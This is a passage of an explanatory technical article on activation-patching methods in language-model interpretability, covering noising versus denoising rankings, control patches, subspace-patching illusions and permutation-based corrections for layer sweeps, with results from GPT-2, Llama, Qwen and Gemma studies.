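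The researchers also tested the effect of distance directly by gradually moving the activation of each of six heads in the indirect-object circuit from its clean value towards its corrupted one. The interaction changed roughly in proportion to the distance, with a negative slope for name mover 9.9 and a positive slope for S-inhibition head 8.6.

### How well the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their average effect under each method. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

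| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, swapped names | Which name is the answer | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The profession in the sentence | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of the first year, to 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | All names, and the repetition | 0.509 |

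In larger GPT-2 models, some correlations were as low as 0.15 and 0.10. At that level, a head's rank under noising barely predicts its rank under denoising. Most heads contribute little to any one task, though, and Spearman's correlation gives the order of these minor heads as much weight as the order of the important ones.

The two versions of the indirect-object task give the cleanest comparison, because the model and the task stay the same. Across tasks, the number of changed words is a poor guide to how well the two rankings agree. The greater-than prompts differ in only one token, but their rankings agree no better than those for the indirect-object prompts with three new names. The formula uses distances between activations, which a researcher cannot determine from the text alone.

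The two high scores may come mainly from using each pair in both orders, rather than from closeness. With swapped names, either sentence in a pair could serve as the clean prompt. Reversing their roles turns noising into denoising, because the researcher puts the same activation into the same run and only the sign of the logit difference changes. In the first invented case, effects of 1 and 3 would become 3 and 1. If a data set contains both orders equally often, both methods average 2 and agree however large the interaction is in each pair. The same holds for subject-verb agreement if the data also include changes from plural to singular. It doesn't hold for greater-than or three new names, where the corrupted prompt is a different kind of sentence from the clean one.

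An earlier version of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* contains some evidence of such cancellation. With swapped names, the heads' summed interactions averaged close to zero but varied more across prompt pairs than their summed pure indirect effects did. A high correlation between averages therefore doesn't show that the interaction is small on each prompt.

### What the interaction does to individual heads

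For the indirect-object task, the researchers published both effects for each of the 26 heads in the circuit. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, with three new names in each corrupted sentence. The table shows seven of the heads, with ranks out of 144. Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

| Head | Type | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
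| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

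Head 9.9 is the most important head in the model under denoising, but its effect under noising is only 11% as large (2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294). The difference is more extreme for head 9.6, which has the second-largest effect under denoising but appears to be one of the most harmful heads under noising.

The pattern reverses for the heads that detect the repeated name and pass the information on. Restoring one of them in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie has almost no effect, because the sentence doesn't contain "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Corrupting the same head in the clean run substantially hurts performance. Head 8.6, for example, ranks first of 144 heads under noising and 133rd under denoising.

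Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. By the published ranks, denoising places 14 of the circuit's 26 heads in its top 26, and noising places 19. Together, the two top-26 lists include 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three are among the four lowest heads in both rankings, as expected for heads that work against the right answer. Patching in both directions and checking both ends of each ranking would have found every head in the circuit, along with some outside it.

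These are averages over many sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect, so a heatmap from one pair could look quite different from the averaged one.

One source of negative interaction is self-repair, in which later heads partly compensate for a disabled head. Researchers have found it in the backup heads of GPT-2 small and also on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports incomplete self-repair across several model families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components restore about 70% of the lost effect, and they expect the original component to remain visible in most cases. Noising would not have revealed head 9.6 as helpful.

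But a negative interaction doesn't by itself identify a backup head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how the effect of each of the eight backup heads changed when they also corrupted the three name movers. Head 10.10, which behaves much like a name mover, has an interaction of −0.368, yet its effect hardly changed. Head 11.2 has almost no interaction, but its effect rose by 0.596. The single-head interaction compares M's effect in two prompts, whereas this test compares M's effect in one prompt with and without particular heads.

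### When the closest prompt hides components

Even if large interactions make rankings unstable, using the closest possible corrupted prompt to avoid them would have hidden part of the circuit in the indirect-object task. All four induction heads fall outside the top 26 with swapped names, but rank 2nd, 8th, 9th and 22nd with three new names and noising.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences in which the position of the repeated name had changed. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. These heads mainly tell later heads where the repeated name first occurred, and say little about which name it is. ("When Mary and John" and "When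 John and Mary" differ in who comes first, but the first and second mention of the repeated name can occupy the same positions in both sentences.)

If the swap exchanges the two names throughout the sentence, the repetition stays where it was. The induction heads then produce nearly the same output in both runs, so δ_M is close to zero and patching them changes little in either direction. The interaction is small in this case because the prompt pair doesn't test what the induction heads do, not because the measurement is more accurate.

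This would also explain an apparent conflict with Zhang and Nanda, who changed only the second "John" to "Mary" and detected induction head 5.5 on every metric. Their prompts are even closer in wording, differing by one name instead of three, but the difference changes which name is repeated. So a close prompt can reveal the head if it changes the information the head carries.

For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues computed their mean ablations from sentences with three new names. An average over ordinary indirect-object sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice.

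Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with narrow changes. They add that a narrow set of prompts makes denoising, which is typically not sensitive enough, more sensitive, and makes noising, which is typically too sensitive, less sensitive. But a researcher who explored only with swapped names could still miss the induction heads.

The choice of corrupted input may matter less in other models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examines how ESM-3, a language model trained on proteins, detects repeated segments. The researchers corrupted the sequences in four ways, including masking and shuffling, searched for a circuit with each, and tested each circuit on the other corruptions. They concluded that the choice affected the circuit's compactness more than its underlying mechanism. However, repeat detection is a narrow task, and all four corruptions disrupted the same repeat.

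### The interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the interaction and reporting it as a warning sign rather than trying to remove it. Ranking heads by the pure indirect effect removes the interaction but misses most of the heads that detect the repetition. A large interaction means that a conclusion about the component depends on the prompts and that ranking components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. A researcher who has already denoised every component needs only one more patched run per component to measure the interaction.

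They take this view from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that an interaction term that statisticians often treat as a nuisance can describe a real process. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The interaction distinguishes this reversible damage from permanent damage, which would cause disease even after the reflux had stopped. Similarly, the output of induction head 5.5 matters only while the rest of the model is processing a sentence with a repeated name.

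Patching two components together can also have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the greater-than task, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 1 with an average lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so patching one layer at a time understates how much the model needs them. Corrupting the MLP in layer 0 together with any one of the next three has a smaller effect than the sum, because those layers use its output and corrupting them does less additional harm once layer 0 is corrupted.

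Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured such dependence for ten heads of the indirect-object circuit. They ran GPT-2 small with all 1,024 combinations of each head either working or replaced by its average output. With the other nine replaced, head 9.9 changed the logit difference by −0.052 and head 4.11 by −0.020, so both looked useless. In the most favourable combinations, the same heads added 0.534 and 0.441. Each additional head doubles the number of runs, so the full circuit of 26 heads would need about 67 million.

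The problem also occurs outside text models. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compares the total effect in models of gene activity with the sum of the effects of individual components. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons, even after allowing for sampling error. The median gap was, by a conservative estimate, 72.5% of the total effect.

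Researchers often check interpretability methods on toy models compiled from short programs, like the one Miller and colleagues studied. The interaction is much rarer in these models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found none in 99 of 129 such programs. Noising and denoising must agree in those 99 models, and a method that ranks their components perfectly may still fail in a trained language model.

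## Controls that test whether the patched content matters

A patch writes a new activation into the model and deletes the original. For some tasks, the deletion alone changes the output.

Suppose a model solves a word problem and answers 12, but answers 15 when a researcher adds a misleading riddle to the prompt. The researcher reruns the prompt with the riddle, copies in the layer 20 activation from the run without it, and the answer returns to 12. The copied activation may have carried information about the problem. Or the patch may have only removed the riddle's influence, so that the model could solve the problem again from the prompt. In that case, almost any other activation might have worked too.

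To separate these explanations, researchers repeat the experiment with a control patch:

| Control patch | Rival explanation it can remove |
|---|---|
| A zero vector | Deleting the original activation is enough |
| A random vector of equal size | Any activation of normal size is enough |
| An activation from a prompt about another item | Any similar prompt would do, so the patch carries nothing about this item |
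| An activation from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens | The patch copies particular words, not the rule |
| The same donor's activation from another layer | The content is not specific to the chosen layer |
| The same donor, patched into an equal number of random heads | Patching that many heads anywhere is enough |

Most of these controls rule out the rival explanation when the patch fails, but the donor with different tokens rules it out when the patch works, because a patch that carries only the rule should work whatever the tokens are.

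### When a random vector works as well

*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* tested cases like the one with the riddle, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The misleading text was either a riddle mixed into the question ("puzzle") or a few worked examples with wrong answers ("few-shot"). The audit included only problems the model solved without the misleading text and got wrong with it, so the recovery rate without a patch is zero.

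Each patch replaced the last token's activation at one layer while the model produced the first token of its response. The model then generated the rest without patching. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Task | Problems | Clean activation | Random vector | Zero vector | Clean activation from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, puzzle | 100 | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
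| Qwen, puzzle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama, few-shot | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen, few-shot | 22 | 45% | 36–50% | 41% | 14% |

For Qwen on the puzzle problems, the clean activation beat the zero vector by 20 percentage points, but a random vector recovered as many answers as the clean activation. The zero vector may therefore have done worse because of its size. A researcher who used only the zero vector as a control would conclude that the content of the activation matters.

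There was no clear difference between the clean activation and a random vector on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Llama's few-shot task, the clean activation was 18 points ahead (95% interval: 8 to 28), but that comparison used only one random seed.

Patching in another layer's activation recovered 12% of the answers on Llama's few-shot task, far fewer than random noise did. The random vector also lacked the chosen layer's content, so a low score on this control doesn't show that the model needed that content. Activations often differ in size between layers, which may partly explain the gap.

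Failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none, so the audit also applies a margin test. Before collecting the test data, the researcher chooses the smallest advantage that would count as large, here 25 percentage points. The label depends on the 95% interval for the clean activation's advantage over a random vector:

- If the whole interval is at or below 25, the result is "identity-light", meaning that the clean activation has no large advantage.
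- If the whole interval is at or above 25, the advantage is strong.
- If the interval is entirely above 0 and includes 25, the advantage is moderate.
- If the interval runs from below 0 to above 25, the test is inconclusive.

Both puzzle tasks count as identity-light, with intervals whose upper bounds are 12 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Llama's few-shot result is a moderate advantage. Qwen's few-shot interval of −18 to 27 is too wide to support a conclusion.

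A margin of 25 points is generous, because an interval from 10 to 24 would still count as identity-light even though the clean activation would clearly be better. The Llama puzzle result passes with a margin of 15 points but not with 10. Smaller margins also need more data, because halving the difference that a test must detect requires about four times as many problems.

The audit also tried donor activations from other problems on Qwen's puzzle task. In an early sample of 30 problems, the clean activation from the same problem recovered 60% of the answers, and one from a different problem recovered 43%. A single donor activation, reused on 31 problems, recovered 55%, compared with 61% for each problem's own activation, 39% for a random vector and 16% for zeros. Since one activation cannot carry the answers to 31 different problems, it might carry something they share, such as the fact that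 the model is starting an ordinary worked solution. But with so few problems, the single donor's lead over the random vector could be chance.

The audit recommends that researchers report whether a claim concerns one layer or a range, how they chose that layer or range, and whether they fixed the choice before rerunning the experiment. They should also compare the clean activation with random, zero, other-layer and donor controls. Anyone who claims that the source of the activation hardly matters should state the largest advantage they would treat as negligible and show that the upper limit of the clean activation's advantage is below it.

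Mogford had a similar problem in a 2026 LessWrong post that replicated a prompt injection study on a small scale. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The original study proposed that these attacks work because the model misidentifies the source of the text. Mogford found that patching could stop an attack, but a random perturbation of equal size stopped it about as well. Mogford therefore could not attribute the effect to the proposed mechanism or rule that mechanism out.

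### When only the right content works

In both of these studies, a disturbance alone could produce the result. A model can solve an arithmetic problem once the riddle stops misleading it, and an attack can fail for many reasons. The controls are less likely to match the real patch when the patch must produce an answer that nothing else in the prompt suggests.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how models plan rhymes. They gave a model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let it write the second. They then ran the same line with "fear" in place of "fright" and copied the activation at that last word into the "fright" run. In one successful case, the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" rather than the "fright" in its prompt.

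For this pair of words, patching the best layer made 96% of the new lines rhyme with "fear" in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. Ma and Rui repeated the patch with a zero vector and with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. With either control, the rate stayed near zero at every layer, and the upper 95% limit never exceeded 17%. The 96% and 90% peaks come from a single pair of lines. Qwen's average peak over five pairs was lower, at 74%, but still far above the controls.

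The result is less surprising in the early layers, where copying the activation at the only changed word is almost the same as editing the prompt. The controls also do not show whether the activation carries the sound of "fear" or the word itself. A donor line ending in "near" could help separate the two.

Ma and Rui's main finding is that in Gemma-3-27B, patching at the last word stops working around layer 30 and patching at the line break after the first line starts to work, peaking at 63% at layer 33. In the other models, patching the line break does almost nothing. Ma and Rui ran the zero-vector and weather-sentence controls only at the last word. At the line break, they instead compared the five heads that attend most strongly from it to the last word with random sets of heads. Patching the five heads, copying only the information they took from that word, gave the new rhyme in 57% of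 completions, while patching random sets never did.

A general disturbance seems unlikely to produce the right rhyme so often. But the zero for random heads may overstate the contrast. In a simpler version of the patch, patching only the top three heads had almost no effect, while patching the top five reached 46%, so a random set of heads might carry some of the information and still score zero.

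### Same rule, different tokens

A donor that shares only the property under study can show more precisely what a patch carries. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used such donors to study how models learn patterns of arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first in an ABA pattern, such as "cat, sun, cat", and the second in an ABB pattern, such as "cat, sun, sun". The prompt gives the model some complete examples, and the model then has to finish a new one.

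Gemma 2-2B completed 16.5% of ABA patterns correctly with one example and 99% with ten. The study copied attention-head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. It divides the relevant heads into three groups. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles, and retrieval heads find the word that fills the next role.

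For the symbolic induction heads, the study compared a matching donor, which contained the same example as the target prompt, with a shuffled-token donor, which followed the same rule but used entirely different words. It also patched an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies on ABA patterns with one example:

| Model | No patch | Induction heads, matching donor | Induction heads, shuffled-token donor | All three groups, matching donor | Random heads |
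|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the shuffled-token donor worked as well as the matching one, so these heads seem to carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the words. The shuffled-token donor produced 69% of the matching donor's gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, and the rest of the gain in those models probably depends on the particular words.

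Llama's induction heads therefore fail the study's requirement that the matching donor beat both controls, even though they provide the clearest evidence of an abstract rule. It makes sense to require the matching donor to beat random heads, but not to require it to beat another donor that shares the property under study.

The random heads are a weak control because the study drew them only from heads that had not shown a significant effect on this task. The control still rules out the possibility that copying any set of about as many heads from a ten-example prompt would help.

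Another comparison keeps the target prompt fixed and changes the donor's rule. The target contains only the first two words of a pattern and no examples, so nothing in it favours ABA or ABB. With activations from an ABA donor, Gemma gave the ABA answer, the first word, 56% of the time, up from 1%. With activations from an ABB donor, it gave the ABB answer, the second word, 72.5% of the time, up from 7.5%. The heads and position were also the same in both cases, so a disturbance unrelated to the rule could have favoured one answer, but not a different answer with each donor.

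The activations might also have already contained the answer, because each donor ended with the same two words as the target. But patching only the retrieval heads gave 17.5% for ABA, so copying an answer from those heads explains only part of the effect.

### A patch along one direction

The patches so far replaced the whole output of a head or layer. A researcher can also patch a single direction, such as one found by a probe. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching one direction can change a model's answer even when patching the whole layer does not. They call this an interpretability illusion.

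For a direction v of length 1, the calculation is:

patched activation = target activation + (donor projection − target projection) × v

Patching along v changes the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and the model's output responds to changes along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Activations along a disconnected direction differ between the prompts but don't affect anything later in the model. Activations along a dormant direction could change the output but have the same value on all normal prompts. If v points diagonally between these directions, it has both properties.

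Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 does the work. Suppose the target input is 1 and the donor input is 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
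| Units 1 and 2, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The target's projection onto the diagonal is 1/√2, and the donor's is 5/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, along the diagonal, which raises units 1 and 2 by 2 each. Unit 2 is now active, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

We can treat units 1 and 2 as a layer and unit 3 as a path around it. Patching the whole layer has no effect, but patching one direction inside it gives the same output as patching the real path. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the layer carries x to the output.

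Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching it produces the desired answer. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, although Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream after layer 8.

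The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

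An MLP layer has plenty of room for disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, its 3,072 hidden neurons write only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. Removing the disconnected part took away most of the MLP direction's effect but made little difference in the residual stream. (In the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three main name movers do not read.)

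A random direction would be a poor control here. The search picks one of the most effective directions available, so a random one would almost certainly do worse, whether or not the layer normally carries the information. For a fairer comparison, Makelov and colleagues ran the same search on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The search can therefore succeed even if the layer has learned nothing, as long as the layer sits between two components that exchange the information. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream instead and checking more than the final answer.

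### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons.

They argue that a test that removes a direction's disconnected part before patching would also reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, they apply this test to unit 3, which everyone agrees carries the input. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looks illusory.

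This calculation depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so unit 3 passes the test. Rescaling therefore makes the discrepancy smaller, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make it larger. The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues either, because the diagonal also passes it. The network has only one connected direction because it has a single output, so removing the disconnected part always leaves the same line.

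They also argue more generally that a disconnected part alone doesn't prove a direction is illusory. A model's activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that accurately describes this variation can include some of those ignored directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 small too weak to count as a finding, because patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Patching the MLP direction did lower the logit difference by 46.7%, and Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure because circuits often spread a signal over several components. Patching one component may remove half the preference without changing the answer, but patching three such components together would change it.

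In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction may only return the donor's answer, and that researchers should fit it on many examples and test it on others. This objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

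Both groups expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common, and both found the name-order information mainly in the residual stream after layer 8. For a localisation claim, the comparison with patching the whole layer matters more than what the effect is called. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole layer does not, we can't conclude from the patch that the layer normally carries the property. The layer might contain two useful signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every layer where the search succeeds.

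### Whether random vectors are fair controls

A random vector of equal size lacks the real activation's internal structure, so it may push the model outside its normal range, as zeros and Gaussian noise can. Wu and colleagues note that ordinary patches use activations that real inputs can produce. A patch along one direction may create activations that no real input would produce. In the three-unit network, every normal state has the form (x, 0, x), but the patch along the diagonal produced (3, 2, 1).

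A control that harms the model's performance can make the real patch look better than it should. In the study of word patterns, adding the average output of the important heads to a prompt without examples raised Gemma's accuracy on ABB patterns from 11% to 88.5%, while adding a random vector of equal length lowered it to 0.5%. Part of the gap between 88.5% and 0.5% therefore reflects damage from the random vector. A vector with the right content can also do harm if it is too large. The study multiplied the heads' average output by 25. Multiplying it by 100 instead lowered accuracy on ABA patterns from 86% to 21.5%. Adding the vector for the opposite rule would have been a more informative control than adding a random vector.

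A random vector can also match the real patch's success rate while working in a different way. The clean activation might restore an arithmetic answer through its content, while the random vector restores it by disrupting the riddle's influence. On Qwen's puzzle task, the two succeeded on 40 and 42 of 100 problems. An estimate based on the width of the interval for their difference is that they shared only about 20 successes, close to the 17 expected if their successes were unrelated. Similar success rates are therefore weak evidence that the two patches work in the same way, though this result doesn't show that the clean activation worked through its content.

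Activations from other real prompts, such as the weather sentence and the opposite-rule donor, avoid much of this problem, and the researcher can choose which content they share with the original donor. These prompts must be chosen as carefully as any other comparison prompt. For example, a donor from another arithmetic problem lacks the answer but still carries whatever is common to arithmetic problems, so if patching from it succeeds, the result can't show that the patch works by disruption alone.

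## Controls that test whether a layer could stand out by chance

A patch can beat every control donor and still be weak evidence about a particular layer. Researchers often choose the layer by patching every layer and taking the one with the highest score, and some layer will score highest even if none of them matters.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and patching has no real effect at any of them. If a researcher tests each layer at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, so the chance of at least one is about 81%. On average, 1.6 layers will appear significant.

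The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 32 ≈ 0.0016. It is safe but can be needlessly strict, because results at neighbouring layers often rise and fall together. If all 32 layers always gave the same result, the sweep would be equivalent to a single test, and the original 5% threshold would be right.

### The max-statistic permutation test

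Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they test thousands of neighbouring points in a scan. Holmes and colleagues introduced permutation tests to the field in 1996, according to the primer *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of tests contains a false positive only if the highest score passes the threshold. To correct for a search with these tests, researchers therefore need to know how high the highest score tends to get when there is no effect.

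For a patching sweep, the steps are:

1. Measure the effect at every layer for each prompt pair. This gives one row of numbers per pair.
2. Compute a score for each layer, such as a t statistic (the average effect divided by its standard error).
3. Pick some pairs at random and reverse the sign of their whole rows. If patching does nothing, a positive effect was as likely as a negative one, so the altered data are as plausible as the real data.
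4. Recompute every layer's score and record only the highest.
5. Repeat this many times, or for every possible combination of signs. A layer's corrected p-value is the proportion of recorded maxima that are at least as high as its real score.

Here is an invented example with four prompt pairs and three layers, using the sum of the effects as the score:

| Pair | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
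| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Four pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs. Layer 10 reaches a sum of 10 in only one of them, the original, so its uncorrected p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. Layer 20 reaches 10 if only pair 3 changes sign, and 12 if pairs 2 and 3 both do. The highest sum across layers is therefore at least 10 in three of the 16 combinations, and the corrected p-value is 3/16, or about 0.19.

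Reversing whole rows keeps the correlation between layers. Layers 10 and 11 have similar effects in the real data and still do after any reversal, so these two layers are less likely to produce a high maximum by chance than two unrelated layers would be. Reversing each cell separately would destroy this similarity and usually make the test too strict.

### A sweep over 32 layers

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this test to Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. It examined whether the model's predictions of survey answers depend on the respondent's identity, which the prompt described with two attributes, such as race and political ideology.

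For each question, Robbani ran 33 copies of the prompt in one batch. In 32 of them, a patch at the tokens that state the identity replaced the outputs of all attention heads in one layer with those from a prompt about another group. As a control, the last copy received the same patch at a randomly chosen layer. A layer scored well if its patch moved the predicted answers further towards the other group's real survey answers than the control patch did. Each of the six attribute combinations had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, or 240 items.

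The table gives the layer with the highest t statistic and its corrected p-value, first with the 240 items as separate data points and then with one average per pair. The last column shows the result of testing layer 11 alone.

| Attributes | Best layer, 240 items | Best layer, 12 pairs | Layer 11 alone, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 (p = 0.0005) | 11 (p = 0.066) | p = 0.0020 |
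| Race and religion | 1 (p = 0.0005) | 8 (p = 0.122) | p = 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 (p = 0.015) | 14 (p = 0.266) | p = 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 (p = 0.036) | 8 (p = 0.210) | p = 0.15 |
| Education and income | 9 (p = 0.143) | 15 (p = 0.822) | p = 0.23 |
| Race and party | 14 (p = 0.177) | 4 (p = 0.524) | p = 0.11 |

Four of the six combinations pass the 5% threshold when the analysis counts the 240 items separately, but none pass when it counts the 12 pairs. Counting pairs is right because the 20 questions about each pair share the same two groups and their quirks. Robbani needed more pairs, since adding questions about the same pairs would not have solved this problem.

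For race and ideology, the t statistic at layer 11 is 3.22. Its p-value is 0.066 if the researcher picked layer 11 because it scored highest in the sweep, and 0.0020 if the researcher chose it beforehand. Robbani had chosen it beforehand because one of its heads represented groups as similar when their real survey answers were similar. Robbani tested two fixed layers for each of the six combinations, and the layer 11 result for race and ideology was the only one of the 12 to survive a Bonferroni correction.

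The max-statistic test had almost no advantage over a Bonferroni correction here, since 32 × 0.0020 = 0.064. This may be because the patches replaced each layer's own head outputs, which overlap less between layers than the residual stream does.

Choosing the layer with the largest average effect would have led to other mistakes. For race and religion, patching layers 7 and 10 moved the predictions by 0.0030 and 0.0026 on average, but the effects varied too much between items to pass even the lenient test. Layer 1 passed that test with an average of only 0.0010 because its effect varied less.

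The random-layer control removes effects that come from patching any layer at all. But Robbani warns that the random layer may itself have a causal effect, which would make the other layers look weaker. If eight of the 32 layers had the same effect and the rest had none, the control's average effect would be a quarter as large, and the measured effect at those eight layers would shrink by a quarter. If all 32 layers had the same effect, the measured effect would be zero everywhere. Robbani therefore repeated the tests with the unpatched prompt as the baseline. The t statistic for race and ideology at layer 11 rose only from 3.22 to 3.24, and none of the conclusions changed.

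If no layer stands out in a sweep, the model may still use the property, because several layers could carry the same information. Robbani could not rule this out for education and income.

### Resampling the prompts

Another 12 pairs of groups might have favoured other layers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation for circuits. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object, subject-verb agreement and greater-than tasks, then repeated each search on 100 bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original data set, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.

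They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
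| New data set from the same general source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

With an index of 0.561, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Redrawing the same prompts changes the circuit more than paraphrasing them. This may be because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of a large data set, so it contains less information than the original. The paraphrase average also excludes subject-verb agreement, for which the researchers wrote no paraphrases.

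The effect of a single connection varies a great deal between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact patching effect was often close to half the average effect. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is 5% of the average. But the search must keep or drop each connection, so a small change can move one across the cut-off. Some of the circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had fewer than ten connections. If two circuits of seven connections share six, their Jaccard index is 6/8, or 0.75.

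Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. None of the averages in the table reaches 0.8. They acknowledge that the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other connections don't appear consistently. They searched for circuits using only edge attribution patching and its variants.

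A researcher can check a layer by repeating the sweep on resampled prompts and counting how often the same layer ranks first. Robbani did something similar for the 1,024 attention heads, choosing the head that best matched the survey data on a random half of the groups and repeating this 200 times. Head 16 in layer 11 ranked first 87 times for religion and party, but no head ranked first more than 22 times for race and religion. A claim about the "best head" for race and religion would therefore have depended mostly on which groups were in the sample.

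### Random labels for probes

Part of a probing result can come from the probe itself, because a flexible classifier with enough training data may learn a task from almost any activations that distinguish one word from another.

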